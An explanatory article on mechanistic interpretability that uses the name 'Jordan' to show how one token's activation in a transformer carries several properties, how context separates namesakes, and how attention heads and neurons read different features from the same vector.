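# How one token's activation carries several properties for different parts of a language model to read

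## What does it mean for one token to carry several properties?

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a passage of text. It processes the passage as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every token it computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, which it uses to make its prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, try to work out what those numbers represent. Names are a convenient place to start because a single name has a spelling, a grammatical role and a type of thing it refers to, and is often shared by more than one person or thing.

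"Jordan" appears in each of these unfinished sentences:

- The capital of Jordan is
- Michael Jordan became famous for playing
- My brother Jordan lost the keys, so

The sentence about the capital should continue with "Amman", so the model has to represent that "Jordan" names a country, and which one. To predict "basketball", it has to identify one particular man. In the sentence about the lost keys, it only has to represent Jordan as a male person for "he" to be a likely next word. "Jordan" is a proper noun in all of these sentences, which limits the grammar of what may follow. If asked to spell the name backwards, the model would need only its letters.

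The single activation at "Jordan" can carry much of this information. How the information gets there, and in what sense the activation carries it, depends on how the model builds the activation.

### How a model builds up an activation

Before a language model predicts anything, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with an integer. The integers only identify the tokens, so nearby numbers don't imply similar meanings. In an example from *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. Tokens also don't always match words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that "Harvard" can be one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "Har" and "vard", when none does.

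A lookup table then turns each integer into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Every "Jordan" starts from the same row of this table, whether it is the kingdom or the brother. Any difference between the two has to come later, from the words around the name. "Token" can mean either an entry in the vocabulary or one occurrence of that entry in a sentence, and the properties discussed here are those carried by the occurrence.

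The models in question are transformers: stacks of layers (96 of them in GPT-3), each with an attention block followed by a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the whole stack in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. For the vector x at one position:

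x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Halfway through the model, the activation at "Jordan" is the token's original row from the embedding table plus everything the layers so far have added. This vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Addition doesn't by itself erase earlier information, but a component can cancel some of it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do this, so what an early layer wrote may not survive to the final layer.

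"Read" and "write" are names for matrix multiplications. A reader is any later component that takes information from an activation, and a writer is any component that adds to it.

Attention heads, which work side by side in each attention block, are the components that move information between positions. From the residual stream each head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and at all earlier ones. The comparison yields weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in proportion to those weights and writes the result into the current position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, leaving out a normalisation step:

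head output at position i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O

Here a(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. The head computes the weights using two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, so where it attends is separable from what it copies. In "The capital of Jordan is", one head might attend from "is" to "Jordan" and copy something about the country, while another attends to the same "Jordan" and copies its first letter. Each head also works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can copy only part of a vector that is thousands of numbers long.

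Heads in these models never draw on later text. "Michael" can change the activation at "Jordan", but "became famous for playing" cannot.

The MLP block processes each position separately, using units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function that suppresses weak or negative results, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) assign these blocks two main jobs. The blocks combine what attention has brought together, for instance "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person, and they retrieve associated facts from the model's weights, such as that this person played basketball. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final token's activation into a score for every entry in the vocabulary,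 and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

### Features as directions

A property of the input that the model represents is a feature. The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, the space of all possible activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation with several active features as a weighted sum:

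activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is a feature's direction, and each x is the strength of that feature for this token. For "Jordan" in the sentence about the capital, the sum might contain sizeable "proper noun", "place name" and "Jordan the country" terms, and many others at or near zero. A set of directions spans a subspace, which may hold one kind of information, such as spelling. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the model can use an arbitrarily complex computation to establish that this "Jordan" is a country.

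This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven. One reason to believe it is that most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear, which makes directions an easy format for its components to use. Another is a long line of findings, beginning with word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But even those classic results are inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

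The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). One counterexample to the strong version is that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that aren't directions. A case close to "Jordan" suggests that linearity can vary between relations within a single model. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear form for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

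Researchers can also fail to find a direction because they looked for the wrong feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readout instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the hypothesis usually combines: that the model stores features linearly, and that something else can then recover them linearly. The second claim is the one that matters for a head that takes its input by matrix multiplication.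 "The country direction" at "Jordan" is therefore best treated as part of a working model that is well supported for some properties and untested for most.

### Compatible properties, rival readings and polysemantic neurons

Suppose a researcher lists the features active at one "Jordan" and finds a dozen. That could mean quite different things.

A token can have several compatible properties at once, and its activation can record them all without contradiction. "Jordan" in the sentence about the capital is a proper noun, a place name, the name of a particular kingdom in the Middle East and a word that begins with J. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) takes the token "apples" in "I love apples but hate oranges completely" and breaks down its activation at the eighth layer of GPT-2 with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network that researchers train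 to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each direction by inspecting the texts that activate it most.

The features active at "apples" included plural nouns, countable nouns, plants, fruits and tokens that end in "s", all of which apply to the word. The labels are human guesses about what each direction tracks, and the breakdown does not establish that GPT-2 used any of these features in that sentence, but it gives a fair idea of how varied the properties in one activation can be.

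Some properties are competing readings of a token. "Jordan" in a given sentence means either the country or the basketball player, and outside of puns it cannot mean both. If the activation carries some of each, the model either has not resolved the ambiguity or has resolved it but kept traces of the other reading. A list of active features does not distinguish compatible properties from competing readings, so a researcher needs outside knowledge to recognize that "place name" fits with "country" but "country" conflicts with "athlete".

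Ordinary words with more than one meaning, such as "bank", raise the same problem. They are called polysemous, and the term's resemblance to "polysemantic" has caused a lot of confusion.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Discovering this required comparing the neuron's behaviour across many inputs, because its activity on any one of them, such as a line of Korean, might have a simple cause. Polysemanticity therefore describes a neuron's behaviour across a body of text, whereas a token carries several properties at once, at a single position.

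Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, though Bricken and colleagues argue that such neurons can arise without it. In superposition, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles to one another. This causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature includes a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. A token can carry several properties without superposition, since a handful of features fits easily into a space of several hundred dimensions.

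Word ambiguity and neuron polysemanticity get mixed up in practice. A neuron that is active for both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank" may be responding to the word itself rather than encoding two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured the extent of this confusion by comparing MLP activations for pairs of sentences, varying separately whether the target word was the same and whether its meaning was the same. In tests with 407 ambiguous words and nine models of up to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they expressed the same meaning with different words. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

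The effect shrinks in later layers, and all nine models are some years old. Still, a fair share of the overlap that standard measures count as packed concepts seems to come from shared spelling. The spelling "bank" is compatible with both of the word's competing meanings, so a neuron that tracks the spelling will be active for either one.

The term "polysemantic token" has no settled use in the literature. Researchers apply "polysemantic" to neurons, and by extension to the features that tools such as SAEs extract, as in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). Informal writing uses the word more loosely. For example, a LessWrong post, *the polysemanticity of polysemanticity in language models*, explains how neurons respond to several compound names partly by observing that "Jordan" alone could be a country or a common name. That ambiguity is in the word itself and would exist even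 if every neuron had only one meaning.

Here, a polysemantic token is a token whose activation carries several properties at once. Nearly every token in ordinary text probably qualifies, but tokens differ in which properties they carry, whether those properties agree, and which of them later parts of the model use. The term does not imply that the word is ambiguous, that any neuron is polysemantic, or that the model has too few dimensions.

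### Present is not the same as used

One of the two main ways researchers study what an activation carries is to train a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property is recoverable from those activations.

An intervention changes all or part of an activation while the model runs, for instance by deleting a direction or swapping in the activation from another sentence. Researchers then compare the output with that of an undisturbed run.

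Probes came into wide use first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates their heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many of the properties that activations contain. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), these now include a sentence's parse tree, factual associations and even the correct answer when the model's output was wrong.

Finding a property in an activation is weak evidence that the model uses it. In a deterministic model the input fixes every activation, as *Before the Choice* (2026) stresses, so a probe cannot reveal information that was not already in the text and the weights. If the activation at "Jordan" merely identifies the token, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn that this token has six letters and can name a country. The probe's success would then reflect what the probe learned. Even a property that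 the model encodes in an easily readable form may serve no purpose in the task. *Before the Choice* cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues, who got high probe accuracy for properties that their models did not need.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues directly tested whether a model uses the properties a probe can read, with a method they called amnesic probing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that they found the directions from which a probe could read a property, removed them, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

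A probe can recover a property from an activation even when the model doesn't use it there, and can miss a property that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Language models may not show the same pattern at a name in a sentence, but these results show that probe accuracy can't be assumed to measure a property's influence on the output.

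Ait Hou and Hwa used both methods on GPT-2. They sorted neurons by whether their activity differed between two senses of a word. Probes could identify the word itself with about 85% accuracy from either group, but they identified its sense with 91% accuracy from the sense-distinguishing neurons and 42% from the others. Replacing the sense-distinguishing neurons' activity with its average lowered the model's accuracy on word sense by 8 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Doing the same to the other neurons lowered it by less than one point. This test scored only word sense, so the other neurons could well matter for spelling or for repeating the word later.

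A positive result from an intervention can be strong evidence that a feature affects a model's output. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic researchers found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, which established only a correlation. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, though the test used a strength that never occurs in normal use.

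A probe would probably detect "country" at the name in "My brother Jordan lost the keys, so", because every "Jordan" starts from the same table row, which may carry that association into any sentence. But the model doesn't need it to predict the next word. Removing the country direction there should leave "he" about as likely as before, while removing it in "The capital of Jordan is" should make "Amman" less likely. Such tests need a control, because deleting part of an activation can do damage regardless of what that part contained. Elazar and colleagues used the removal of an equal number of randomly chosen directions as their control.

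## What does the activation at an ambiguous name contain, and when does context settle its meaning?

Every "Jordan" has the same embedding row, whether the name refers to the kingdom, the basketball player or someone's brother. Older methods such as Word2vec and GloVe, both from the 2010s, gave each word only a single fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Many researchers thought that one vector could not capture a word's separate meanings, and some trained a separate vector for each meaning instead.

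### One fixed vector for several meanings

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the meanings are still there, added together. Their example is "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They claim that its fixed vector is roughly a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ · v(tie, the garment) + α₂ · v(tie, the drawn match) + α₃ · v(tie, the act) + …

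The vectors on the right are those that training would have produced if someone had first labeled each "tie" in the text with its meaning. Each weight is the share of occurrences with that meaning. If "Jordan" named the country in 60% of its occurrences and a person in the other 40%, its vector would be about 0.6 times the country vector plus 0.4 times the person vector.

Arora and colleagues explain why an ambiguous word's vector mixes its senses. They model text as the output of a slowly drifting topic, and prove that under this model a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its neighbours' vectors. For "tie", that average is a mixture of the average over the garment uses and the average over the match uses, weighted by how often each occurs. A linear transformation preserves such mixtures, so the word's vector is a mixture of the vectors for the two senses.

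Real words have no known vectors for their separate meanings, so the researchers made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for each invented word. With ten pairs, the trained vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sum, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7. The approximation is fairly loose, though, since even with ten pairs the squared error was about 30% of the predicted vector's squared length.

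Any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its terms. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice with sparse coding, searching for about 2,000 directions, shared by the whole vocabulary, such that each word's vector is close to a combination of at most five of them. The method works because the directions are shared, so one that helps to rebuild "tie" must also help to rebuild "trousers" and "blouse". For "tie" it returned directions for clothing, league seasons, goalless scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers direction is a mistake, and the researchers say that the final one or two directions often are.

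In another test, on 200 ambiguous words, the method picked four meanings for each word from a list of 20 candidates. About 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true meanings. Non-native English speakers did about as well on the same test.

The sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) still cites "tie", a stock example of superposition. But unlike an activation, a fixed vector has to hold competing readings side by side, with nothing to indicate which one applies. In a transformer, that is true only of the token's starting row in the embedding table. Transformers also learn their embedding tables differently from word2vec, so the frequency-weighted sum is a reasonable guess about the row for "Jordan", not an established fact.

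### Joining the pieces of a name

Once vectors depend on context, each occurrence of "Jordan" gets its own vector, and the earlier words can start to separate the possible meanings. The word immediately before the name is often the most informative. "Michael" makes the basketball player far more likely, but the association with basketball belongs to the full name rather than to either word alone, so the model has to detect the pair.

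The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied this step in *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts. They tested the open model Pythia 2.8B on the names of about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. At the "Jordan" position, attention heads in the model's first two layers copy in information about "Michael" from the position before. The result is close to the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. The MLPs in the next five layers then turn this sum into an activation from which a linear readout can recover the sport. When the team ran those five MLPs on their own, they led to the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

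The sum alone could not have done it. A linear readout of a sum gives each name a basketball score equal to its first name's score plus its surname's, and so

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan were both basketball players. If both score above the threshold for "plays basketball", at least one of the two invented people on the right must also score above it. Any readout that adds up evidence from separate tokens has this problem, whatever the scores are.

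A non-linear step removes it. Let is_Michael be 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, define is_Jordan likewise, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". This is a logical AND, and a single MLP neuron can compute something very like it.

The team's simplest hypothesis was that Pythia works this way, with many neurons that each perform an AND on the raw tokens and write out everything the model has stored about the person. Three experiments gave evidence against this hypothesis.

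- The five MLPs should have worked independently of one another, but cutting the connections between them did noticeable damage.
- The same neurons should have mattered for every fact about a given person. The team checked nine facts about Michael Jordan by disabling neurons one at a time, and found almost no overlap. The exception was the pair formed by his draft year and an Olympic year, perhaps because both are years.
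- The neurons that supply the sport to later heads should have computed the AND themselves. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the effect arose there, and earlier layers had already done the rest.

Two findings counted against the other hypothesis, in which early MLPs scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to that of every other name, even one that shares a token with it, and later MLPs look up the scrambled vector. A probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although scrambling should leave no trace of the sport until the lookup begins. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for athletes' real names than for made-up combinations of the same names, although scrambling should affect all names alike. A weaker version, in which the early layers mostly scramble, may hold. Those layers do break up the additive structure of the names considerably,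 but the team found the weaker version very hard to falsify.

One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its activity with its average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron was polysemantic, since it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

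The team judged that it had "mostly failed" at its main aim, to explain how the weights of those five MLPs store the table that links names to sports. It did show, more modestly, that within the first several layers the activation at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" comes to carry a property that neither token supplies on its own. The evidence comes from one model, three sports and two-token names.

The study also left out most of the ambiguity in names. "Michael Jordan", for example, is the same pair of tokens whether it refers to the basketball player or the computer scientist. The team guessed that a model either ignores the less famous namesake or retrieves a mix of facts about both people, which later layers sort out using the context.

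### Separating namesakes

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well the context does this sorting. They took sentences from Wikipedia-style text in which each name was already labelled with the person, place or organisation it referred to. About 30,000 of these sentences contained an ambiguous name, drawn from 602 names shared among 1,386 entities. They ran GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on the sentences and recorded the activation at the last token of each name.

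They scored each name's ambiguity by the entropy of its referents:

H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of the name's occurrences that refer to entity i. A name that always refers to the same entity has an entropy of zero. "Ohio" meant the state 198 times and the river 12 times. "Oxford" meant the English city 26 times, the university 13 times, and the town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. With natural logarithms, these counts give an entropy of about 0.2 for "Ohio" and 1.2 for "Oxford".

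If a model distinguishes namesakes, its activations for one entity should lie close together and separate from those for other entities with the same name. Sakata and colleagues averaged the activations for each entity to get a centre, then assigned every activation to its nearest centre. They measured how much of each group belonged to a single entity and what share of an entity's mentions ended up in its group. The F1 score combines these two measures and reaches 1 when the grouping is perfect. To compare layers and models, they summarised the F1 scores at different levels of ambiguity as a single number, the area under the curve (AUC).

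At their best layer, the models reached an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9, well above fixed word vectors. In Llama-2 7B, the AUC was 0.38 at layer 0, before any attention, and 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. In the clearest example, "Georgia", the country and the American state were mixed together at layer 0 because both start from the same embedding row. By layer 8 they formed two distinct clusters.

The same layers also brought the activations for different names of one entity closer together, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". Llama-2 7B's score on this task rose from 0.30 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, then declined in later layers. By layer 8, then, closeness between activations depends much less on spelling than it did at layer 0. The researchers suggest that the later decline may occur because predicting the next word disturbs information about who or what the current word refers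 to.

Very few dimensions are enough for this separation. When Sakata and colleagues reduced Llama-2 7B's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 20, the F1 score was still 0.90, only 3% lower than before. The full set covered 7,877 entities, too many for each to have its own dimension, so an entity must correspond to a position in the 20-dimensional subspace rather than to a dedicated "Jordan the country" direction.

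The researchers reduced the activations to 20 dimensions partly as a precaution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors scored almost perfectly, because each vector helps to set the centre of its own group. In 20 dimensions random vectors scored close to zero, so the models' scores there are meaningful. But the researchers chose those dimensions by linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. The result shows that a small subspace distinguishes the entities when the labels are used to find it, but not whether any later part of the model reads from that subspace. The AUC figures have the same limitation because they also come from 20-dimensional versions of the activations.

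A further experiment came closer to testing whether the model uses the information in these activations. The researchers inserted the activation at a name in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", which they put to Llama-2 13B after ten worked examples. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The options in their example are San Diego and San Francisco, which a model can tell apart by spelling, so the result is weaker evidence about namesakes than about names in general. The model answered correctly more often for entities with better-separated activations, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.18.

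Sakata and colleagues gave the models every sentence twice in a row, as in "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris", and recorded the activation at the name's second appearance. They did this because the first "Alice" comes before "Paris", so its activation cannot contain anything about Paris.

### Words that come after the name

A left-to-right model enforces this restriction inside each attention head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

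Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key. The mask M is zero where a position attends to itself or an earlier one, and minus infinity where it would attend to a later one. Softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. Since this holds in every layer and the MLPs work on one position at a time, later text cannot affect an earlier position, even indirectly. Software that runs these models therefore computes each token's keys and values once and stores them for reuse as the text grows.

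If one text opens with "Jordan borders" and another with "Jordan dunked", the activation at "Jordan" is the same in both at every layer, because there are no earlier words and the information that would settle the meaning isn't available at that position. Anything useful the model holds there must serve both continuations. It can hold that the word is a proper noun, that it may be a country or a person, and probably some facts about each. The activation is in much the same position as the fixed vector for "tie", so it probably also leans towards the more frequent reading.

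The model has to settle the meaning at "borders" or later. A head at that position can attend back to "Jordan" and copy part of the activation there. An MLP can then combine this with the verb, as Pythia's MLPs combine "Michael" with "Jordan", and write "country" into the stream at "borders". The activation at "Jordan" does not change, so it stays ambiguous however long the text runs. If the text continues "Jordan borders Syria, and its capital is", a head that attends back to the name for facts can still read both meanings there, so the information that selects the right facts must come from later positions.

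In "In the NBA, Jordan", the clue comes before the name, so heads at "Jordan" can attend to "NBA" in an early layer. That leaves many layers in which the MLPs can add facts about the basketball player. By the middle of the model, the activation may hold mainly one reading, and a later head would have less ambiguity to resolve. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, however. A model could also leave the name's activation largely unchanged and settle its meaning at the next token, where heads can attend to both "NBA" and "Jordan".

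The activations at two occurrences of an ambiguous name in one passage can therefore represent different things. In "Jordan borders Syria. Jordan also has a short coastline", the second "Jordan" comes after "borders Syria", so its activation can represent the country alone. Repeating sentences has the same effect in Sakata and colleagues' experiment. Their 0.87 is for a name that follows a complete copy of its own sentence, so it probably overstates how well an activation separates namesakes at first mention, especially when the name opens the text.

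Research on ordinary ambiguous words has begun to trace which components bring in context, and when. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) searches two small Pythia models for attention heads that carry disambiguating cues to the ambiguous word, and tests their causal influence. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares different meanings of the same word in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three models, the representations of the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the next-word predictions diverged most in the final layers.

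An intervention suggests that the models keep the distinction in late layers. When Scott and colleagues swapped late-layer activations between contexts, the output changed, so the small differences that remained between the activations determined the prediction. Similarity between whole vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether the distinction survives at that depth. The late decline in Sakata and colleagues' scores for differently spelled names thus has a second possible explanation, which is that the information is still present in a form that distances between activations do not capture well.

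### Whether the model has facts about the name

An activation can also record whether the model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

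They then applied sparse autoencoders at the last token of each name and counted how often each feature was active for known and for unknown entities. They wanted features that separated the two groups for all four types of entity, so they ranked each feature by its score on the type where it did worst. They also excluded any feature that was often active on random text. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist.

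To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the name and at the tokens that end the user's question. The model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. As a control, they added directions from randomly chosen SAE features. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across the whole set of questions.

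Part of the effect seems to come through attention. Certain later heads normally attend from the end of the question to the name and copy facts from it. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name made these heads attend to it less, even for names the model had facts about. A single activation at "Jordan" can therefore carry both facts about a person and a signal that affects whether later heads copy them.

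The additions were about twice the length of the activation itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, such a large addition doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues found stronger evidence that it does when they altered the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Later work has reused the features. For instance, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to make a model forget chosen entities. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same pair of features in Gemma 2 2B to separate what steering can do from what the model's own mechanism does.

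Recognising a name also differs from determining whom it refers to. "Jordan" on its own should be familiar to any of these models under several readings, and a "known" signal would not indicate which reading made it familiar.

### Wrong readings despite enough context

*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) examined models' answers rather than their activations. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B, on 49 names that each belong to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Ford. It first confirmed that every model could describe both readings of every name when told which one to describe.

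Then they asked for a property that fits only one reading, with prompts such as "Provide the founding year for Apple". They scored only whether the model answered about the company, regardless of whether the year was right. The models chose the correct reading 80.0% of the time on average without further hints, and 90.5% when the prompt named the type, as in "company Apple". Across both kinds of prompt, the average was 85.3%, with individual models ranging from 77.6% for Gemma, the smallest, to 91.9% for GPT-4o.

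Without a hint, the models answered 85.4% of questions correctly when the question called for their default reading of a name, and 74.5% when it called for the other reading. The researchers identified the default readings in a separate test, by asking each model to group the names by what they had in common. All six models took the animal names as animals and the fruit names as fruit, but took people's names such as Boeing and Ford as companies. When asked for the date of birth of "Boeing", no model gave a person's, but for "Tesla" they often gave the inventor's.

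The default readings tended to match whichever bearer of the name had more Wikipedia page views. Sedova and colleagues used these views as a stand-in for frequency in the training data, which they could not examine. One would expect this pattern if a name's starting vector leaned towards its most common meaning and the context sometimes failed to outweigh it, but testing only the model's answers can't establish that this is the cause.

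The left-to-right constraint does not explain these failures, because in "Provide the founding year for Apple" the words that settle the meaning come before the name, so heads at "Apple" could attend to them. Either the activation at "Apple" did not incorporate the clue, or it did and later components failed to use it. Distinguishing these cases would require a probe and an intervention at the name, but Sedova and colleagues examined only outputs.

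The models also contradicted their own answers. When the researchers asked each of the six models to confirm facts taken from its own answers, none confirmed all of them. When asked whether Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, GPT-3.5 answered no and then gave the same date as the correct one.

A longer context can mention several people or places with the same name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models sets of documents about different people or places that shared a name, and asked questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" A complete answer had to match each Michael Jordan with his own education. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions and Mistral 7B to 43%. Some of the failed answers merged facts about different people as if they were one person.

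Both tests date from 2024 and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their percentages may not describe current systems. The merged answers still show a problem that better disambiguation at each name would not solve by itself. Even if the activation at every "Jordan" in the documents represents the right person, the "Jordan" in the question comes after all of them and could equally well mean any of those people, so the model has to keep the candidates separate while it writes the answer.

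## How can different components read different things from the same vector?

When a text opens with "Jordan", the activation at the name can carry both "country" and "basketball player". Every attention head in the next layer receives that same vector. Each head multiplies it by its own weights, as does each neuron, so they can extract different information from it.

### What neurons and heads compute

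A neuron takes one dot product. If x is the activation, r is the neuron's input weights and b is a constant called the bias, the neuron computes

z = r · x + b

and adds g(z) · w to the residual stream, where g is a non-linear function and w is the neuron's fixed output vector. In GPT-2 small, x consists of 768 numbers and z is only one. The activation can change in any of the 767 directions at right angles to r without affecting z at all.

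A head first compares positions. For the current position i and an earlier position j, it computes

q(i) = x(i) · W_Q

k(j) = x(j) · W_K

score(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √64

where 64 is the size of a query or key in GPT-2 small. Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights a(i,j), which scale what the head copies from each position. Since W_V and W_O, which determine what it copies, are separate from W_Q and W_K, a head might attend to "Jordan" because it is a proper noun, and copy something about the country.

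For a fixed query, the score is the dot product of x(j) with one direction, W_K times the query. The head therefore scores earlier tokens much as a neuron would, except that the current token determines the read direction.

A head works in only 64 dimensions, so its combined value-output matrix has rank at most 64, and at least 704 of the activation's 768 dimensions have no effect on what it copies. The head still copies a little of most features unless training has arranged their directions to prevent it, because a randomly chosen direction has, on average, a twelfth of its squared length inside any given 64-dimensional subspace.

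### Reading an invented "Jordan"

Suppose that the activation at "Jordan" contains three features, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

h = 1.0 · noun + 0.6 · country + 0.9 · player

Here "noun" is short for "proper noun". The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is 0. A reader whose weights match the "player" direction therefore gets

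h · player = (1.0 × 0) + (0.6 × 0) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.9

and a reader whose weights match "noun" gets 1.0. Neither result would change if the country feature were ten times as strong.

Now take a neuron that adds the player feature, subtracts the country feature and has a bias of −0.2. Its output is ReLU(0.9 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1. If a different context lowers "player" to 0.2 and raises "country" to 0.9, the sum is −0.9 and the neuron outputs 0.

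| Reader | Player 0.9, country 0.6 | Player 0.2, country 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| noun | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| player | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(player − country − 0.2) | 0.1 | 0 |

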